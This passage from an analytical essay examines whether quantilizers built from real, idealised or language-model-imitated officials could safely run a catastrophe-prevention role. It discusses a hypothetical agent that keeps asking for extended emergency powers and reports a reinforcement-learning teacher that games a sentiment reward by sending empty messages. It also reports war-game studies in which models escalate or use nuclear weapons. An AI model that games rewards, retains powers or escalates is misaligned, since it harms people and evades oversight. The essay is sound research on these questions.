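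The danger is greatest when force helps close outbreaks quickly. Persuading a frightened man may take days, while holding his arm takes a minute, and the official target was to vaccinate a village in two or three days. The score does not account for his fear. Suppose teams used force in 50 of 1,000 decisions about refusing households near a patient, and 40 of those 50 were among the 100 decisions that closed outbreaks fastest. Force would make up 5% of the base distribution but 40% of the quantilizer's choices at q = 0.1.

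That result depends on force being faster than the alternatives. If food, guards and persuasion by a religious leader ended outbreaks just as quickly, ranking would leave force's share at about 5%. Both kinds of action became more common by 1975, so a sample from that year would at least give the quantilizer decent options near the top, while a sample from early 1973 would hardly include Jones's rented house.

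Weniger, who went on to work on vaccine safety, thinks vaccinators probably also spread hepatitis B during ordinary vaccinations by reusing needles without sterilising them properly. Ranking would do little to reduce this risk because it was present however fast an outbreak closed.

Distrust can also carry over from one programme to another. According to California Healthline's *Bodies Remember*, India's coercive family planning campaign made some people resist smallpox vaccinators. Greenough suspects that coercion in the smallpox campaign made some people resist later vaccines, much as the CIA's vaccination ruse did in Pakistan. A score that covers only one disease leaves out the damage to efforts against others.

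### Choosing a source because it succeeded

Success is a poor reason to choose a reference actor, but it is the main reason smallpox eradication is an attractive source. The official history calls early June 1974 the low point of the Indian programme. Airline and railway workers had gone on strike, fuel prices had doubled, and drought had sent refugees across Bihar. The state's health minister gave the staff one more month before he would switch to mass vaccination. If the campaign had then collapsed, nobody would now propose copying its decisions, even though the decisions themselves would be the same.

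A fair sample would include campaigns that looked just as promising when they began. In 1955 the WHO set out to eradicate malaria, mainly by spraying houses with the insecticide DDT. The campaign cleared the disease from many countries but largely left out sub-Saharan Africa, where malaria was worst. Mosquitoes became resistant to DDT, parasites became resistant to the main drug, and money ran short. In Sri Lanka, cases fell below 20 in 1963 but were back to around half a million by 1969. That year the WHO gave up worldwide eradication as a near-term goal.

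Staff in the smallpox campaign were right to keep to their strategy when senior officials told them it was failing. Staff in the malaria campaign also persisted, but in many places the spraying had stopped working. A quantilizer that copied only the smallpox staff would overestimate how often persistence works.

Failures also show that precautions can do harm when the threat does not materialise. In early 1976, an influenza virus resembling the one behind the 1918 pandemic infected about 230 soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, and killed one. President Ford announced a plan to vaccinate every American. Clinics opened in October and vaccinated about 45 million people, but the virus never spread beyond the base. In December the government suspended the programme because doctors were reporting Guillain-Barré syndrome, a disorder that can cause paralysis, among vaccinated people. Investigators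 later estimated about one extra case for every 100,000 vaccinations, or roughly 450 people.

David Sencer, who directed the US Center for Disease Control, recommended that programme. His agency also supplied many of the epidemiologists who fought smallpox in India and Bangladesh, and he interviewed Weniger in 2008. A designer who picked sources by their success would copy the agency's work abroad in 1975 but leave out its work in the United States a year later.

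This kind of selection distorts both the score and the estimated harm. Suppose that ten governments each order mass vaccination against a feared epidemic, and each programme injures 450 people. The epidemic reaches only one country, where the vaccine saves 5,000 lives. A designer who studied only that country would expect such an order to save 5,000 lives, but the average over all ten is 500, only slightly more than the 450 people each programme injures. If failed programmes also injure more people than successful ones do, a designer who studies only successes will underestimate the average hidden cost, and the resulting cost bound will be too low.

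Even a fair sample would not have led a quantilizer to reject the swine flu programme. If officials gave a repeat of 1918 a 2% chance and expected it to kill 500,000 Americans, vaccinating everyone could save up to 10,000 lives on average. Stockpiling the vaccine until the virus spread would have avoided nearly all the injuries but scored slightly lower because of the delay. Immediate vaccination would therefore rank higher, unless the designers used the 1976 figures to subtract expected vaccine injuries from the score.

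### Why smallpox was an easier target

Doctors had used a smallpox vaccine since 1796. The disease produced a visible rash, had no animal host and usually left survivors immune. Villagers sometimes hid patients, but the virus could not find out where the searchers were going and avoid them, as a terrorist group could.

The campaign could also check that smallpox was gone. *The Certification of Eradication*, another chapter of the official history, lists methods including searches for unreported cases, surveys of pockmarked faces and laboratory tests. In 1978 the WHO offered $1,000 for a confirmed case, and none of the many reports it received turned out to be smallpox. There is no comparable way to establish that nobody is planning an attack with a pathogen.

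Both superpowers wanted the campaign to succeed. The Soviet deputy health minister, Viktor Zhdanov, proposed eradication in 1958, and his country donated vaccine. The United States sent epidemiologists. But both countries kept the virus. Ken Alibek, a senior scientist in the Soviet biological weapons programme who moved to the United States in 1992, said the programme had produced smallpox by the tonne. Most people alive today have never had the vaccine, so such a weapon would be more dangerous now than before eradication.

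The United States and Russia each still keep official stocks of the virus in one laboratory. WHO teams inspect both laboratories with the governments' agreement, and member states have repeatedly put off a decision to destroy the stocks. The campaign never had to take the virus from a government that wanted to keep it, so a quantilizer that copied the campaign would have no example of how to do so.

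## Imagined ideal officials

Every real record either lacks actions that the catastrophe-prevention role requires or includes them alongside serious harm. Designers might therefore define γ as what a fully informed, impartial and incorruptible official would do, instead of copying real people.

Philosophers have described imagined ideal people since at least the eighteenth century, when David Hume and Adam Smith explained moral judgement by the reactions of a well-placed spectator. They wanted to know what makes an act right, and most later accounts were written for the same purpose. Building a base distribution from these imagined people is a new use for them.

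### Observers, virtuous agents and copies of a careful person

The American philosopher Roderick Firth gave the best-known modern version in a 1952 article, *Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer*. On his theory, calling an act right means that any ideal observer would react to it with approval. According to a summary published by the Swiss university EPFL, the observer knows every non-moral fact, can perceive or imagine everything vividly, has no stake in the outcome, is free of passion, is consistent, and is otherwise a normal person. Firth left moral facts off the list because it would be circular to define rightness by the approval of someone who already knows what is right. Jason Kawall explains that in such theories, acts are right because the observer would favour them, so the observer does more than detect rightness. Firth's observer only reacts to acts and never has to perform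 any.

In *On Virtue Ethics* (1999), the philosopher Rosalind Hursthouse counts an action as right exactly when a virtuous person would characteristically do it in the same situation. This is closer to what a quantilizer needs because it describes what someone would do, and "characteristically" even sounds like a frequency. She makes an exception for tragic dilemmas, where the right decision is still the one a virtuous person would make, but the act may be too terrible to call right or good. An official deciding whether to shoot down a hijacked airliner might face such a dilemma.

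A third approach starts with a real person and improves the conditions in which that person thinks. Paul Christiano's version is HCH, short for "humans consulting HCH". Suppose someone has to decide whether to seize a laboratory's shipment. She can put smaller questions to copies of herself, such as what the ingredients could make, who owns the laboratory and what the law allows. Each copy can consult further copies before answering, and she uses the answers to decide. HCH is an ideal because nobody can copy a person thousands of times. Christiano proposed approximating it with iterated amplification, which repeatedly trains a model to imitate a person who has help from the previous model.

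Abram Demski goes further in *Recursive Quantilizers II*, where the system itself helps determine what is safe. His basic unit is a system that can answer ordinary questions, rate other such systems, and identify which distribution over them is safe to sample.

1. People supply a first safe distribution over question-answering systems and a first way of scoring them.
2. A quantilizer selects from that distribution, which yields a new distribution over systems.
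3. Two systems drawn independently from the new distribution supply the next score and the next safe distribution.
4. The process repeats until another round changes nothing.

No system grades itself, so an independently drawn grader may catch a system's mistakes. Human feedback always controls the first round, and later rounds are meant to interpret that feedback less literally. In principle, designers who can't say what an ideal official would do could ask the finished system.

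### Why an ideal is attractive

An ideal official has no scandals to filter out. Designers don't need secret files to find out how often it abused anyone, and they don't have to decide whether to copy the cautious years or the permissive ones. They can also describe what it would do in a job that has never existed, which seems to fix poor coverage, the worst defect of the gentler actors. The Iraq inspectors' car chase may be a one-in-a-thousand event in the International Atomic Energy Agency's record, but an ideal inspector would give chase whenever the situation called for it.

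Imagining ideal officials also seems to solve the problem of hidden harms that were too common to allow a strict cut-off. An impartial drug reviewer would care as much about patients who die waiting as about patients who die from a bad drug, so needless delay would be rare in γ. An impartial spy would care about foreigners. Because the ideal official already considers these people, γ would protect them even if the score left them out.

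This argument works for any harm that a designer can foresee and write into the description. But a quantilizer has to act on that description, and it differs from the ideal official in what it knows, how it chooses and who can trust it.

### The squash player and the emergency

*Free Agency* (Watson, 1975) describes a squash player who has just lost humiliatingly and wants to smash her opponent in the face with the racquet. Gary Watson used the case to show that people can desire things they do not value at all. The philosopher Michael Smith later used it for a different purpose, which *Sound Advice and Internal Reasons* (Tubert, 2016) explains. A fully rational version of the player would keep her temper, walk over and shake hands. If the actual player walked over, she would lose control and hit her opponent, so she should leave the court and calm down.

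Emergency powers are another example. According to Roman tradition, Rome made Cincinnatus dictator for six months to rescue a trapped army, and he resigned on the sixteenth day and went back to his farm. Julius Caesar accepted the same office several times and in 44 BC took it for life. A designer imagining an ideal official in a crisis may well conclude that the official would accept the powers, because an ideal official would be certain to give them back.

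A quantilizer has no such assurance, because it chooses one action at a time. Accepting the powers scores well. Weeks later, returning them does not reduce risk, while keeping them for another month might reduce it slightly. Suppose the designers think there is a 99% chance that the ideal official would then return the powers and a 1% chance that he would ask for one more month. With q = 0.01, the quantilizer always asks for the extra month, and asks again when it ends.

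An ideal official's knowledge is as hard to copy as their temper. Suppose that 1,000 laboratories have ordered the same ingredients and 20 of them are preparing an attack. An official who knows every fact raids only those 20, so the official's harmful share is zero. An agent that knows only that the official raids 2% of such laboratories can't tell which ones to raid. If it raids each with a 2% probability, it will also carry out about 20 raids, but on average fewer than one will find a plotter, and about 1.96% of its decisions will be raids on innocent people. If raids score highest, a quantilizer with this base distribution and q = 0.02 raids all 1,000 laboratories. Wrongful raids then make up 98% of its decisions, which is the maximum under the harmful-share bound.

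Smith's remedy is to ask for the ideal person's advice instead of copying what that person would do. Smith (2004), in *Ethics and the A Priori*, says that what I have reason to do depends on what my idealised self would want me to do in my actual, less-than-ideal circumstances. Overton (1996), reviewing Smith's original paper, describes this as asking what the better man would do if he were me. An adviser who knew that the quantilizer could not be relied on to return emergency powers would tell it not to take them, and one who knew that it had only a tip about the laboratory would tell it to get a court order or send inspectors.

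The advice model fixes both examples, but only because we know what is wrong in each. Tubert argues that the adviser must take as given the agent's abilities and any desires that don't depend on its other desires. For a quantilizer, that would include everything missing from its score. Designers would have to imagine the advice without the ideal adviser's knowledge of what is missing, yet the quantilizer was supposed to protect them from faults they hadn't found.

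Advice also has to make sense to the person receiving it. Shemmer (2011) argues in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* that my fully informed self can reasonably want me to want only what its information could support if it could reliably convey that information to me. Applied to officials, this rules out the blind raids. It also removes most of the advantage of full information, because an adviser limited to evidence the agent has or could get is much like an experienced, careful human official.

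### Why a perfect official wouldn't need an auditor

Robert Johnson's 2003 paper *Virtue and Right* raised a related difficulty for accounts like Hursthouse's. In Van Zyl's version, from *What About Ought?*, a chronic liar takes a series of steps to improve his character. The steps seem right by common sense, but no virtuous agent would ever be in his position, so they can't be what a virtuous agent would do there. Nieswandt and Hlobil, in *Virtues for the Imperfect*, note that such counterexamples can be constructed by finding any circumstances that only a less than fully virtuous person could be in, and in which there is still a right thing to do. Johnson also discusses people who avoid temptation.

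The same category includes much of what makes real officials tolerable, such as getting a second signature, keeping a log for the inspector general, disclosing their investments, and leaving office when their term ends. An incorruptible official who is never wrong about the facts doesn't need any of this to stay honest. If designers take the ideal literally, γ gives these acts little or no probability, and no cut-off can restore an act that γ leaves out. The missing acts matter a great deal, since the earlier actors behaved as well as they did largely because somebody could stop them.

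Philosophers have proposed several solutions to this problem. Tiberius, in *How to Think About Virtue and Right*, proposes defining right action by the virtuous agent's reasons rather than actions. The virtuous agent cares about honesty, which gives the liar a reason to reform. Sean McAleer gives four more solutions in *Four Solutions to the Alleged Incompleteness of Virtue Ethics*. On the first, an act is wrong only if a vicious person would do it. On the second, self-improvement is wrong by the virtuous agent's standard but still good to do. The other two rely on the Chinese philosopher Mengzi's idea of righteousness as fitting the situation, and on whether an act respects, expresses or promotes virtue. Kawall argues in *Virtues, Ideal Observers, and the Foundations of Normativity* (2001) that rightness depends on ideal observers' judgements rather than on how virtuous people behave. An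 observer can approve of the liar's efforts without needing to make them.

Curzer (2023) thinks it is better to give up ideals, and he calls using them as goals "pernicious". He wants to replace three doctrines, including the doctrine that right acts are those a virtuous agent would characteristically do.

An ideal official may accept audits, knowing that other people can't tell whether an official is incorruptible and shouldn't have to take it on trust. If so, checks belong in γ after all. Actions that include them would still tend to rank low, because a second signature takes time and the score can't measure any risk it removes. Suppose the ideal official seeks approval in 95% of urgent cases and acts at once in the other 5% because nobody is available to ask. If acting at once scores higher, a quantilizer with q = 0.05 will never seek approval in these cases. To keep the checks, designers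 have to either impose them from outside, so that the agent cannot act without them, or include them in the score.

A quantilizer samples actions, and a list of good reasons doesn't determine how much probability each action should get. This is another problem for replies that appeal to reasons or judgements, even if they give the correct account of right action.

### Whether full information settles what to want

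David Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, rejects as unworkable the theory that a life is good for someone to the extent that it contains what that person would want if fully informed. To compare lives properly, the informed self would have to know what living each one is like, and knowing one can make another impossible to know. An official judging mass surveillance, for instance, would need to know what it is like to live under it without suspecting anything, and also what it is like to watch the screens. Nobody can accurately hold both experiences in mind at once, because the first depends on being unaware of the surveillance.

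Sobel considers ways around this. The informed self might live the lives one after another, but each would change how the next one felt. It might instead forget each life before starting the next and remember them all at the end. It would then remember conflicting judgments, and it could not learn how to weigh them from more facts.

One answer is that this demands too much. People make rough comparisons all the time, and an account that leaves some pairs of lives unranked may still rank most of them. An official's decisions are also narrower than a choice between whole lives. Someone who values privacy above almost everything and someone who hardly notices its loss can agree that a court should let officials seize a pathogen shipment. I think this answer succeeds for everyday decisions. It is weakest for the measures that rank highest, watching everyone and jailing people on thin evidence,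 because the verdict on them depends on how much a person minds them.

People reasoning from full information might also end up with different desires. Smith argues that the desires we would have with complete information and no conflicts among them could justify something only if we all shared them. He concedes that we might not, in which case there would be no reasons of the kind he describes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2008), Richard Joyce accepts Smith's account of reasons but thinks that the desires people end up with depend on the ones they started with. Overton sees no obvious reason why reasoning from full information would change all of a person's arbitrary desires.

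The encyclopedia also lists philosophers' competing ideas of an idealised person: someone with full information, someone who has completed what Richard Brandt called cognitive psychotherapy, someone vividly aware of everything relevant, someone who deliberates without error from existing motives, someone practically rational, and someone ideally virtuous. A designer has to choose among these before asking what the official would do.

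### A cost bound with nothing measured in it

All of these objections apply to ideals in general, but using one in a quantilizer raises another problem. The quantilizer's bound on expected harm requires the probabilities in a base distribution and an estimate of the harm expected under it. An investigator can estimate these for doctors or detainees by counting what they have done, but no one has ever observed an ideal official act.

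If designers are certain what the ideal official would do in each situation, γ puts all its probability on that one act. The quantilizer then takes that act at every cut-off, and the ranking has no effect. The ranking can matter only if γ is spread over several acts, and the spread usually comes from the designers' doubts. Suppose they give a 90% probability that the ideal official would seize the laboratory's shipment under a court order, 9% that he would send inspectors, and 1% that he would raid the laboratory without a warrant. With the scores used earlier, in which the raid ranks first, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 chooses the raid 10% of the time and the court order otherwise. At q = 0.01 it always chooses the raid. Imitating the designers' best guess would have been safer, because selecting by score favors whichever of their mistakes scores highest.

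The harmful share h in this case is the probability that the designers have misjudged what a good official would do, weighted by how badly. The designers have to estimate h themselves. If they put it at 0.1%, the bound is 1% at q = 0.1 and 10% at q = 0.01. If the true value is 5%, the correct bounds are 50% and 100%, and the designers would have no way to learn this before the agent acted. Assuming that the ideal official never does harm doesn't help, because setting h = 0 makes the bound zero at every cut-off and so allows arbitrarily strong selection purely on the strength of that assumption. The assumption is also questionable, since even Hursthouse's virtuous agent sometimes does terrible things in tragic dilemmas.

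The theory allows designers to assume both the trusted distribution and its average error. MIRI's *Robust Delegation*, by Demski and Garrabrant, derives the bound by "stipulating" them. If the reference actor is real, designers can later check these assumptions against the actor's record. An imagined official has no record, so the bound is just the designers' assumed average error divided by q.

Researchers could try to measure how an ideal official would act by asking a panel of experienced people what the official would do in thousands of cases, or by prompting a language model to play the role. This would produce real frequencies of opinions, but the harm done by following those opinions would still be unknown. Researchers could partly test the panel on past emergencies, for example by giving it only the facts available in early 1976 about the influenza at Fort Dix and asking whether an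 ideal official would vaccinate the country. However, anyone who recognised the case would know the answer, and the test would measure the panel's judgement only in the kinds of emergencies that have already happened.

Unlike Firth's observer, the person copied in HCH is real, so designers can set her thousands of questions and count her bad answers. If one in 1,000 is bad and a decision uses 10,000 copies, about ten bad answers will go into it. The damage they do depends on how she divides up problems and whether other copies catch the errors, which her error rate on single questions doesn't measure. Demski and Garrabrant add that she has to break problems down without setting off harmful computations. With so many copies, she could easily run a brute-force search and get a solution that merely exploits the measure of success. Demski says that HCH therefore needs rules against such computations,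 and that no one has yet written the full set.

### Asking the system which distribution is safe

Recursive quantilizers still depend on stipulation. The system works out later safe distributions for itself, but people have to supply the first one, and its errors carry over into every later round. Demski points out that repeated selection also weakens the guarantee. If the risk of catastrophe is at most 1% in each round, the bound on the total risk over 100 rounds is 100%, which rules nothing out.

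Demski thinks the risk per round might fall if each round improves both the scoring and the safe distribution, because the system would get better at recognising catastrophes. A commenter on his essay suggests requiring each new system to halve the risk. If the first round carried a 1% risk, the total would then stay below 2% however many rounds there were (1% + 0.5% + 0.25% and so on). But the previous system estimates each new system's risk, so one bad estimate could cause a catastrophe. Demski says it isn't clear how to show that the improvement would be large enough.

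Demski also doubts that the first safe distribution would actually be safe. A good question-answering system has to fit a lot of human feedback, so only a tiny fraction of candidates qualify, and q must be at least that small. For each good candidate there may be many others with coherent but quite different values, any of which would be catastrophic. Suppose one candidate in a million is good and ten in a million are coherent but wrong. Then the probability of catastrophe in the safe distribution is at least ten times q, so the bound guarantees nothing even in the first round. The comment proposes sampling only small changes to a system that people already trust. That would help if few small changes were dangerous, but a single altered answer could do harm several rounds later, and the designers would again need a trustworthy system to start from. Demski comes to suspect that quantilizers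 are the wrong foundation for his project.

### Whose ideal?

Designers would also have to agree on what the ideal official thinks of surveillance, coercion and sovereignty, which make up much of the job. The British philosopher R. M. Hare imagined an "archangel" with superhuman knowledge and no human weaknesses, and argued that it would choose whatever best satisfied everyone's preferences taken together. An official modelled on the archangel would jail a hundred innocent people for each real plotter if that saved enough lives. An official modelled on Immanuel Kant's ethics would refuse, because jailing them treats them merely as a means. Kant also wrote in 1795 that no state should forcibly interfere in the constitution and government of another, so this official would hesitate to send inspectors into a country that refused them, whereas Bostrom's world authority would send them in.

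No one can apply Hursthouse's criterion without first deciding what virtue requires of a person who could prevent an attack by secretly reading the neighbours' letters. Honesty and care for others seem to conflict here, and admirable people have disagreed about the right choice.

Firth's theory assumes that all ideal observers would react in the same way. *Absolutist-Dispositional Meta-Ethics and Genuine Moral Disagreement* (2022) argues that the theory can explain how people really disagree about right and wrong. On this view, people who dispute a policy disagree about how the same observer would react to it. That is a reasonable account of their dispute, but it doesn't tell a designer which side is right.

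Designers who can't decide which ideal official to imagine might divide the probability among several, in proportion to how plausible they find each one. Suppose they give 10% to an archangel who would put everyone under camera surveillance and 90% to officials who would refuse. Universal surveillance removes more risk than anything the other officials would do, so it ranks first. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 would choose it every time, even though its designers were 90% confident that an ideal official would refuse.

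## Language models playing the part of officials

Designers who can't agree on what an ideal official would do could use a language model instead. Models learn to continue text that people wrote, including memoirs, meeting minutes, court judgments and inquiry reports, so a model can continue a description of a crisis with what an official does next, even if nobody has held that official's job. Designers can then generate a thousand continuations and count how often each action appears to get a base distribution.

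### Sampling officials from a model

In *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, Adam Jermyn calls this a natural way to build a quantilizer. His prompt tells the model that it is "a good person who wants to accomplish" some task and asks it to describe how it intends to do so. The agent draws many answers, scores them and returns the best. Jermyn points out that the model may continue the text as someone who only believes they are good. The officials who ran COINTELPRO, for example, probably believed they were good people.

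Jermyn mainly argues that such an agent becomes more dangerous as it becomes more powerful. One sample is roughly what a random good person would do, so it is very unlikely to be a plan for taking over the world or to solve a hard problem in quantum chemistry. Asking for an "extremely capable" person improves the answers, but a very capable biologist may also invent something that makes engineered pandemics easier. Drawing many samples and keeping the best increases both capability and danger further. The best answer may come from a better biologist than any now alive, or from a deceptive AI pretending to be one.

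He is right about rare actions, because selection can multiply the probability of a brilliant plan and a disastrous one by the same factor, 1/q. His argument is weaker for common failures such as inaction, because a mild cut-off like q = 0.5 can remove them while at most doubling the probability of harmful actions.

Jermyn also thinks the method uses too much computation for what it achieves. Keeping the best of 1,000 samples takes 1,000 times the computation of drawing one, and it supplies only about ten bits of selection, since 2 to the power of 10 is roughly 1,000. Each further bit doubles the computation. He suspects that developers would do better to train a bigger model for longer.

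A commenter replies that Jermyn's essay makes the wrong comparison. Quantilizers are meant to be safer than agents that optimise without a model of human behaviour, and nobody proposed them as a way to make that model safer. This seems fair, because a designer who wants better performance than an average official's would otherwise usually train an agent directly on the score. But the commenter adds two conditions, that the training distribution is in fact safe and that the task does not need much filtering. The catastrophe-prevention role may well meet neither, because the useful actions are rare and the text that describes them also describes coups and secret prisons.

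Another commenter proposes gradually raising the model's standard for ordinary good work by training it on its own outputs. The developers would then never have to ask for an extraordinary biologist. Jermyn concedes that small steps might avoid a sudden jump from imitating people to imitating a deceptive machine, but he still finds it plausible that a continuous path leads from the median human to a very dangerous model.

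### When a good model predicts a single action

A quantilizer needs a spread of actions to choose from, and a very accurate imitation model might not supply one. Suppose the model predicts an official's behaviour in a situation so accurately that it gives 99.9% probability to one response. With any cut-off well above 0.001, the quantilizer will choose that response nearly every time. With a stricter cut-off, it can choose from the remaining 0.1%, but that remainder may consist mostly of the model's mistakes. The official could deliberately act at random to add variety, but it isn't clear how a person would do that well.

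A better approach is to vary the incidental circumstances of a decision. People often fail to carry out a plan because they never thought of it, rather than because they considered and rejected it. A designer could therefore ask what the official would do if the options came in a different order, if the room were slightly colder, or if an unrelated word had just come to mind. The answers would form a distribution of the official's own actions. This works only if the varied details give the official no reason to decide differently. Temperature is a reason to wear a coat or leave it behind, and the hour at which a tip arrives might affect whether a judge is available to sign a warrant.

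Designers could also have the model imitate many officials instead of one, since officials disagree. The γ column in the pathogen laboratory example represents this approach. But the catastrophe-prevention role has no group of officials whose disagreements the model could learn.

Current models are far from near-certain about which option to choose. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 151 scenarios about nuclear policy, written by experts in international relations. Varying the state that the model advised and adding sentences about the stakes turned these into 9,514 prompts. Each model answered every prompt five times, with the options reshuffled each time. In scenarios about escalating a conflict, models gave the same answer all five times on 43% of prompts, ranging from 25% for DeepSeek-V3.2 to 72% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview.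 On 24% of the escalation prompts, a model's five answers included both a nuclear option (a nuclear threat or strike) and a non-nuclear one.

The model's answers vary widely, which might reflect real disagreement among the people whose writing it learned from, or might be noise. Jensen and colleagues have no answers from human experts to compare them with. The difference matters because a quantilizer treats noisy answers as real options. If a nuclear threat appears in one answer out of five and scores highest, a quantilizer with q = 0.2 will make the threat every time.

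### Actions that the person would never take

The cost bound limits the quantilizer's harm relative to the distribution it samples from. When that distribution is an imitation model, the bound says nothing directly about the person being imitated. The gap between the two can be large, and the usual way to express it is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For two distributions π and β over actions, it is

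KL(π‖β) = Σ π(a) · log(π(a)/β(a)).

The KL divergence of π from β is the average evidence, per action, that an observer would gain for π over β if π were choosing. It is zero when the two are identical, and infinite if π sometimes takes an action that β never takes. A quantilizer makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as it is under its base distribution, so its KL divergence from that distribution is at most log(1/q). For q = 0.01, this limit is about 4.6 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. Developers of language models often limit or penalize the same quantity to keep a model close to its original behaviour while they train it for a high score.

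The order of the distributions in a KL divergence matters. Training an imitation model makes KL(person‖model) small, which ensures that the model gives probability to what the person does, but does much less to stop it from giving probability to things the person would never do. Suppose an official never raids a site without a warrant, and a model imitates her perfectly except that it gives such a raid a probability of 1%. Then KL(official‖model) is only about 0.01 nats. If the raid scores highest, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 will choose it every time. KL(quantilizer‖model) is then 4.6 nats, which q = 0.01 allows, but KL(quantilizer‖official) is infinite. A designer who set h to the official's own rate of zero would have wrongly calculated that such raids were impossible.

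More data can remove an error like this from familiar situations, where the data repeatedly shows the official declining to raid, but *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) proves that it cannot do so in new situations. The paper's imitation model is an idealised Bayesian learner. It assigns a probability to every computable hypothesis about how the person behaves, gives shorter programs more weight, and updates on everything the person has done. The proof runs roughly as follows.

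1. Take any hypothesis that fits the person's record so far.
2. Choose an event E that has never happened, and build a second hypothesis. It matches the first until E happens, and from then on it predicts whatever actions achieve a nearly maximal score.
3. The program for the second hypothesis is longer than the first by some number of bits, Δ. If both E and the score are simple to describe, Δ is small.
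4. The two hypotheses have made identical predictions up to now, so no amount of past data favours one over the other. The second therefore keeps at least 2^−Δ times the weight of the first.
5. When E happens, a share of about 2^−Δ of the model's probability belongs to score-maximising behaviour. An agent that selects for score can switch to that behaviour at a cost of at most Δ bits of KL divergence.

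Write ξ for the imitation model, U for the score, and K(x) for the length in bits of the shortest program that computes x. For any target v below the best achievable score, some policy π beats v after E, with a divergence in bits of

KL(π‖ξ) ≤ d + K(U) + K(E) + K(v·ξ).

The constant d covers the code for searching through plans and is the same for every event and every length of record. The last term is a technicality, included because the search requires the product of ξ and v as an input, where ξ is the probability that the model gave to the history so far.

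The length of the person's record does not appear in the bound. A longer record helps only because it already includes more of the simple events, so the next unprecedented one takes more bits to describe. Cohen and colleagues show that this number of bits grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare the problem to self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

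An agent in an ordinary job might wait a long time for an unprecedented event that is simple to describe, but the catastrophe-prevention role begins with one. "An official may enter any site on Earth" and "one office can halt a line of research in every country" are short descriptions of things that have never been true. The record of every real official is consistent with the hypothesis that officials behave decently until they get such powers and then do whatever scores highest. Some people would say history makes this hypothesis quite likely, but the proof does not depend on its being true.

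The threat to a quantilizer depends on Δ. If the extra program takes 100 bits, the guaranteed share is about one in 10^30, and at that share an agent that draws 1,000 answers will almost certainly never see such an action. Reinforcement learning, which trains an agent by rewarding high scores, is more exposed because it moves towards high-scoring behaviour and doesn't have to draw it by chance. The idealised learner also cannot be built. For a quantilizer with a moderate cut-off, the danger is serious only if real models give simple, inhuman behaviour far more probability than the theorem guarantees.

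### The teacher who said nothing

Cohen and colleagues tested this with Mixtral, a language model trained only to predict text. One copy played a student in a written conversation. An agent trained by reinforcement learning played the teacher, and its reward depended on how positive a small sentiment model scored the student's replies. The agent's KL divergence from Mixtral's predictions over the whole conversation could not exceed 10 nats in some runs and 20 nats in others. A quantilizer that chose among whole conversations would have the same limits at q = 1/22,026 and q = about 1/485,000,000, respectively.

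The agent, playing the teacher, learned to send empty messages. The student tended to send an empty reply, which the sentiment model rated as neutral, worth half of the maximum reward. With the 20-nat limit, the agent also switched from double to single spacing to fit more of these exchanges into the conversation. GPT-3.5, acting as a judge, preferred the unmodified Mixtral teacher to the trained one in 85% of comparisons at the lower limit and 89% at the higher.

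Real teachers almost never behave like this. Cohen and colleagues think it implausible that even one in 22,000 conversations in Mixtral's training data has a teacher who repeatedly ignores remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you." They didn't count such conversations, but they seem likely to be right. If they are, the agent stayed within 10 nats of the model while moving more than 10 nats from the people the model had learned from.

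The way the agent used its limit is more worrying than the silence. The first few empty messages were unlikely under Mixtral and used up much of the limit. After that, Mixtral predicted more silence, so staying silent used almost none of what remained. When the researchers lengthened the conversations without raising the limit, silence became more common at 20 nats and stayed about as common at 10. A quantilizer that ranks whole plans could have the same problem. Once a transcript shows an official detaining three people without charge, a fourth detention looks normal, so a plan may need only one or two improbable steps at the start.

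The experiment doesn't confirm every part of the theory. Silence was a simple policy, but the researchers didn't show that it was simple because it was optimal, which is the explanation in the proof. They call the result bad but not catastrophic. They propose an imitation model that asks a human for help when plausible hypotheses disagree, but nobody yet knows how to compute one efficiently.

### Comparisons with real experts

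The best direct comparison with people is a war game in *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024). In it, 214 national security experts in 48 teams advised the American president in a fictional crisis with China near the Taiwan Strait. Each team had 21 possible actions over two moves. By the second move, an AI-enabled American weapon had misfired and caused casualties among Chinese militia. Three OpenAI models then simulated teams of players in the same game.

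GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 actions about as often as the experts did, compared with 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. But GPT-3.5, the oldest of the three, was also the most inclined to fire on Chinese vessels. The count hides such differences because it treats all actions as equally important. The overlap is therefore poor evidence that a model would make a good γ, since selection may favour one of the five actions on which GPT-3.5 and the experts differed.

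The models also escalated more often than the human teams after a cautious start. Of the human teams that chose de-escalatory actions in the first move, 65% took aggressive ones in the second, compared with 73% for GPT-4, 85% for GPT-3.5 and 86% for GPT-4o, although the margins of error are wide. Lamparth and colleagues describe a "farcical harmony" among the simulated players, who rarely disagreed even when prompted to, while the human players argued with each other.

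The researchers told the models that everyone on a team was a strict pacifist, and in other runs that everyone was an aggressive sociopath. This made no statistically significant difference to the models' actions, which is the study's most important result for Jermyn's proposal. If descriptions that strong don't change what a model does, telling it to be a good official won't do much either. But all three models are now old, and later ones respond far more to their prompts.

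In another 2024 study, by Rivera and colleagues, language models acted against each other without human players. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes a 14-day crisis in which eight simulated nations chose from 27 options ranging from negotiation to war. All five models tested showed some initial escalation. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports that peaceful actions were still more common than escalatory ones, and that violent or nuclear actions were rare outliers. That rarity is somewhat reassuring if an agent samples once, but much less so if it selects from the top 1% by a score that happens to favour a first strike.

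Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, ran a longer contest between newer models. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear-armed superpowers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, both sides announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. The 30 options ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. Only Gemini chose all-out nuclear war deliberately, and it did so once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because a random accident built into the game escalated a choice that was already extreme.

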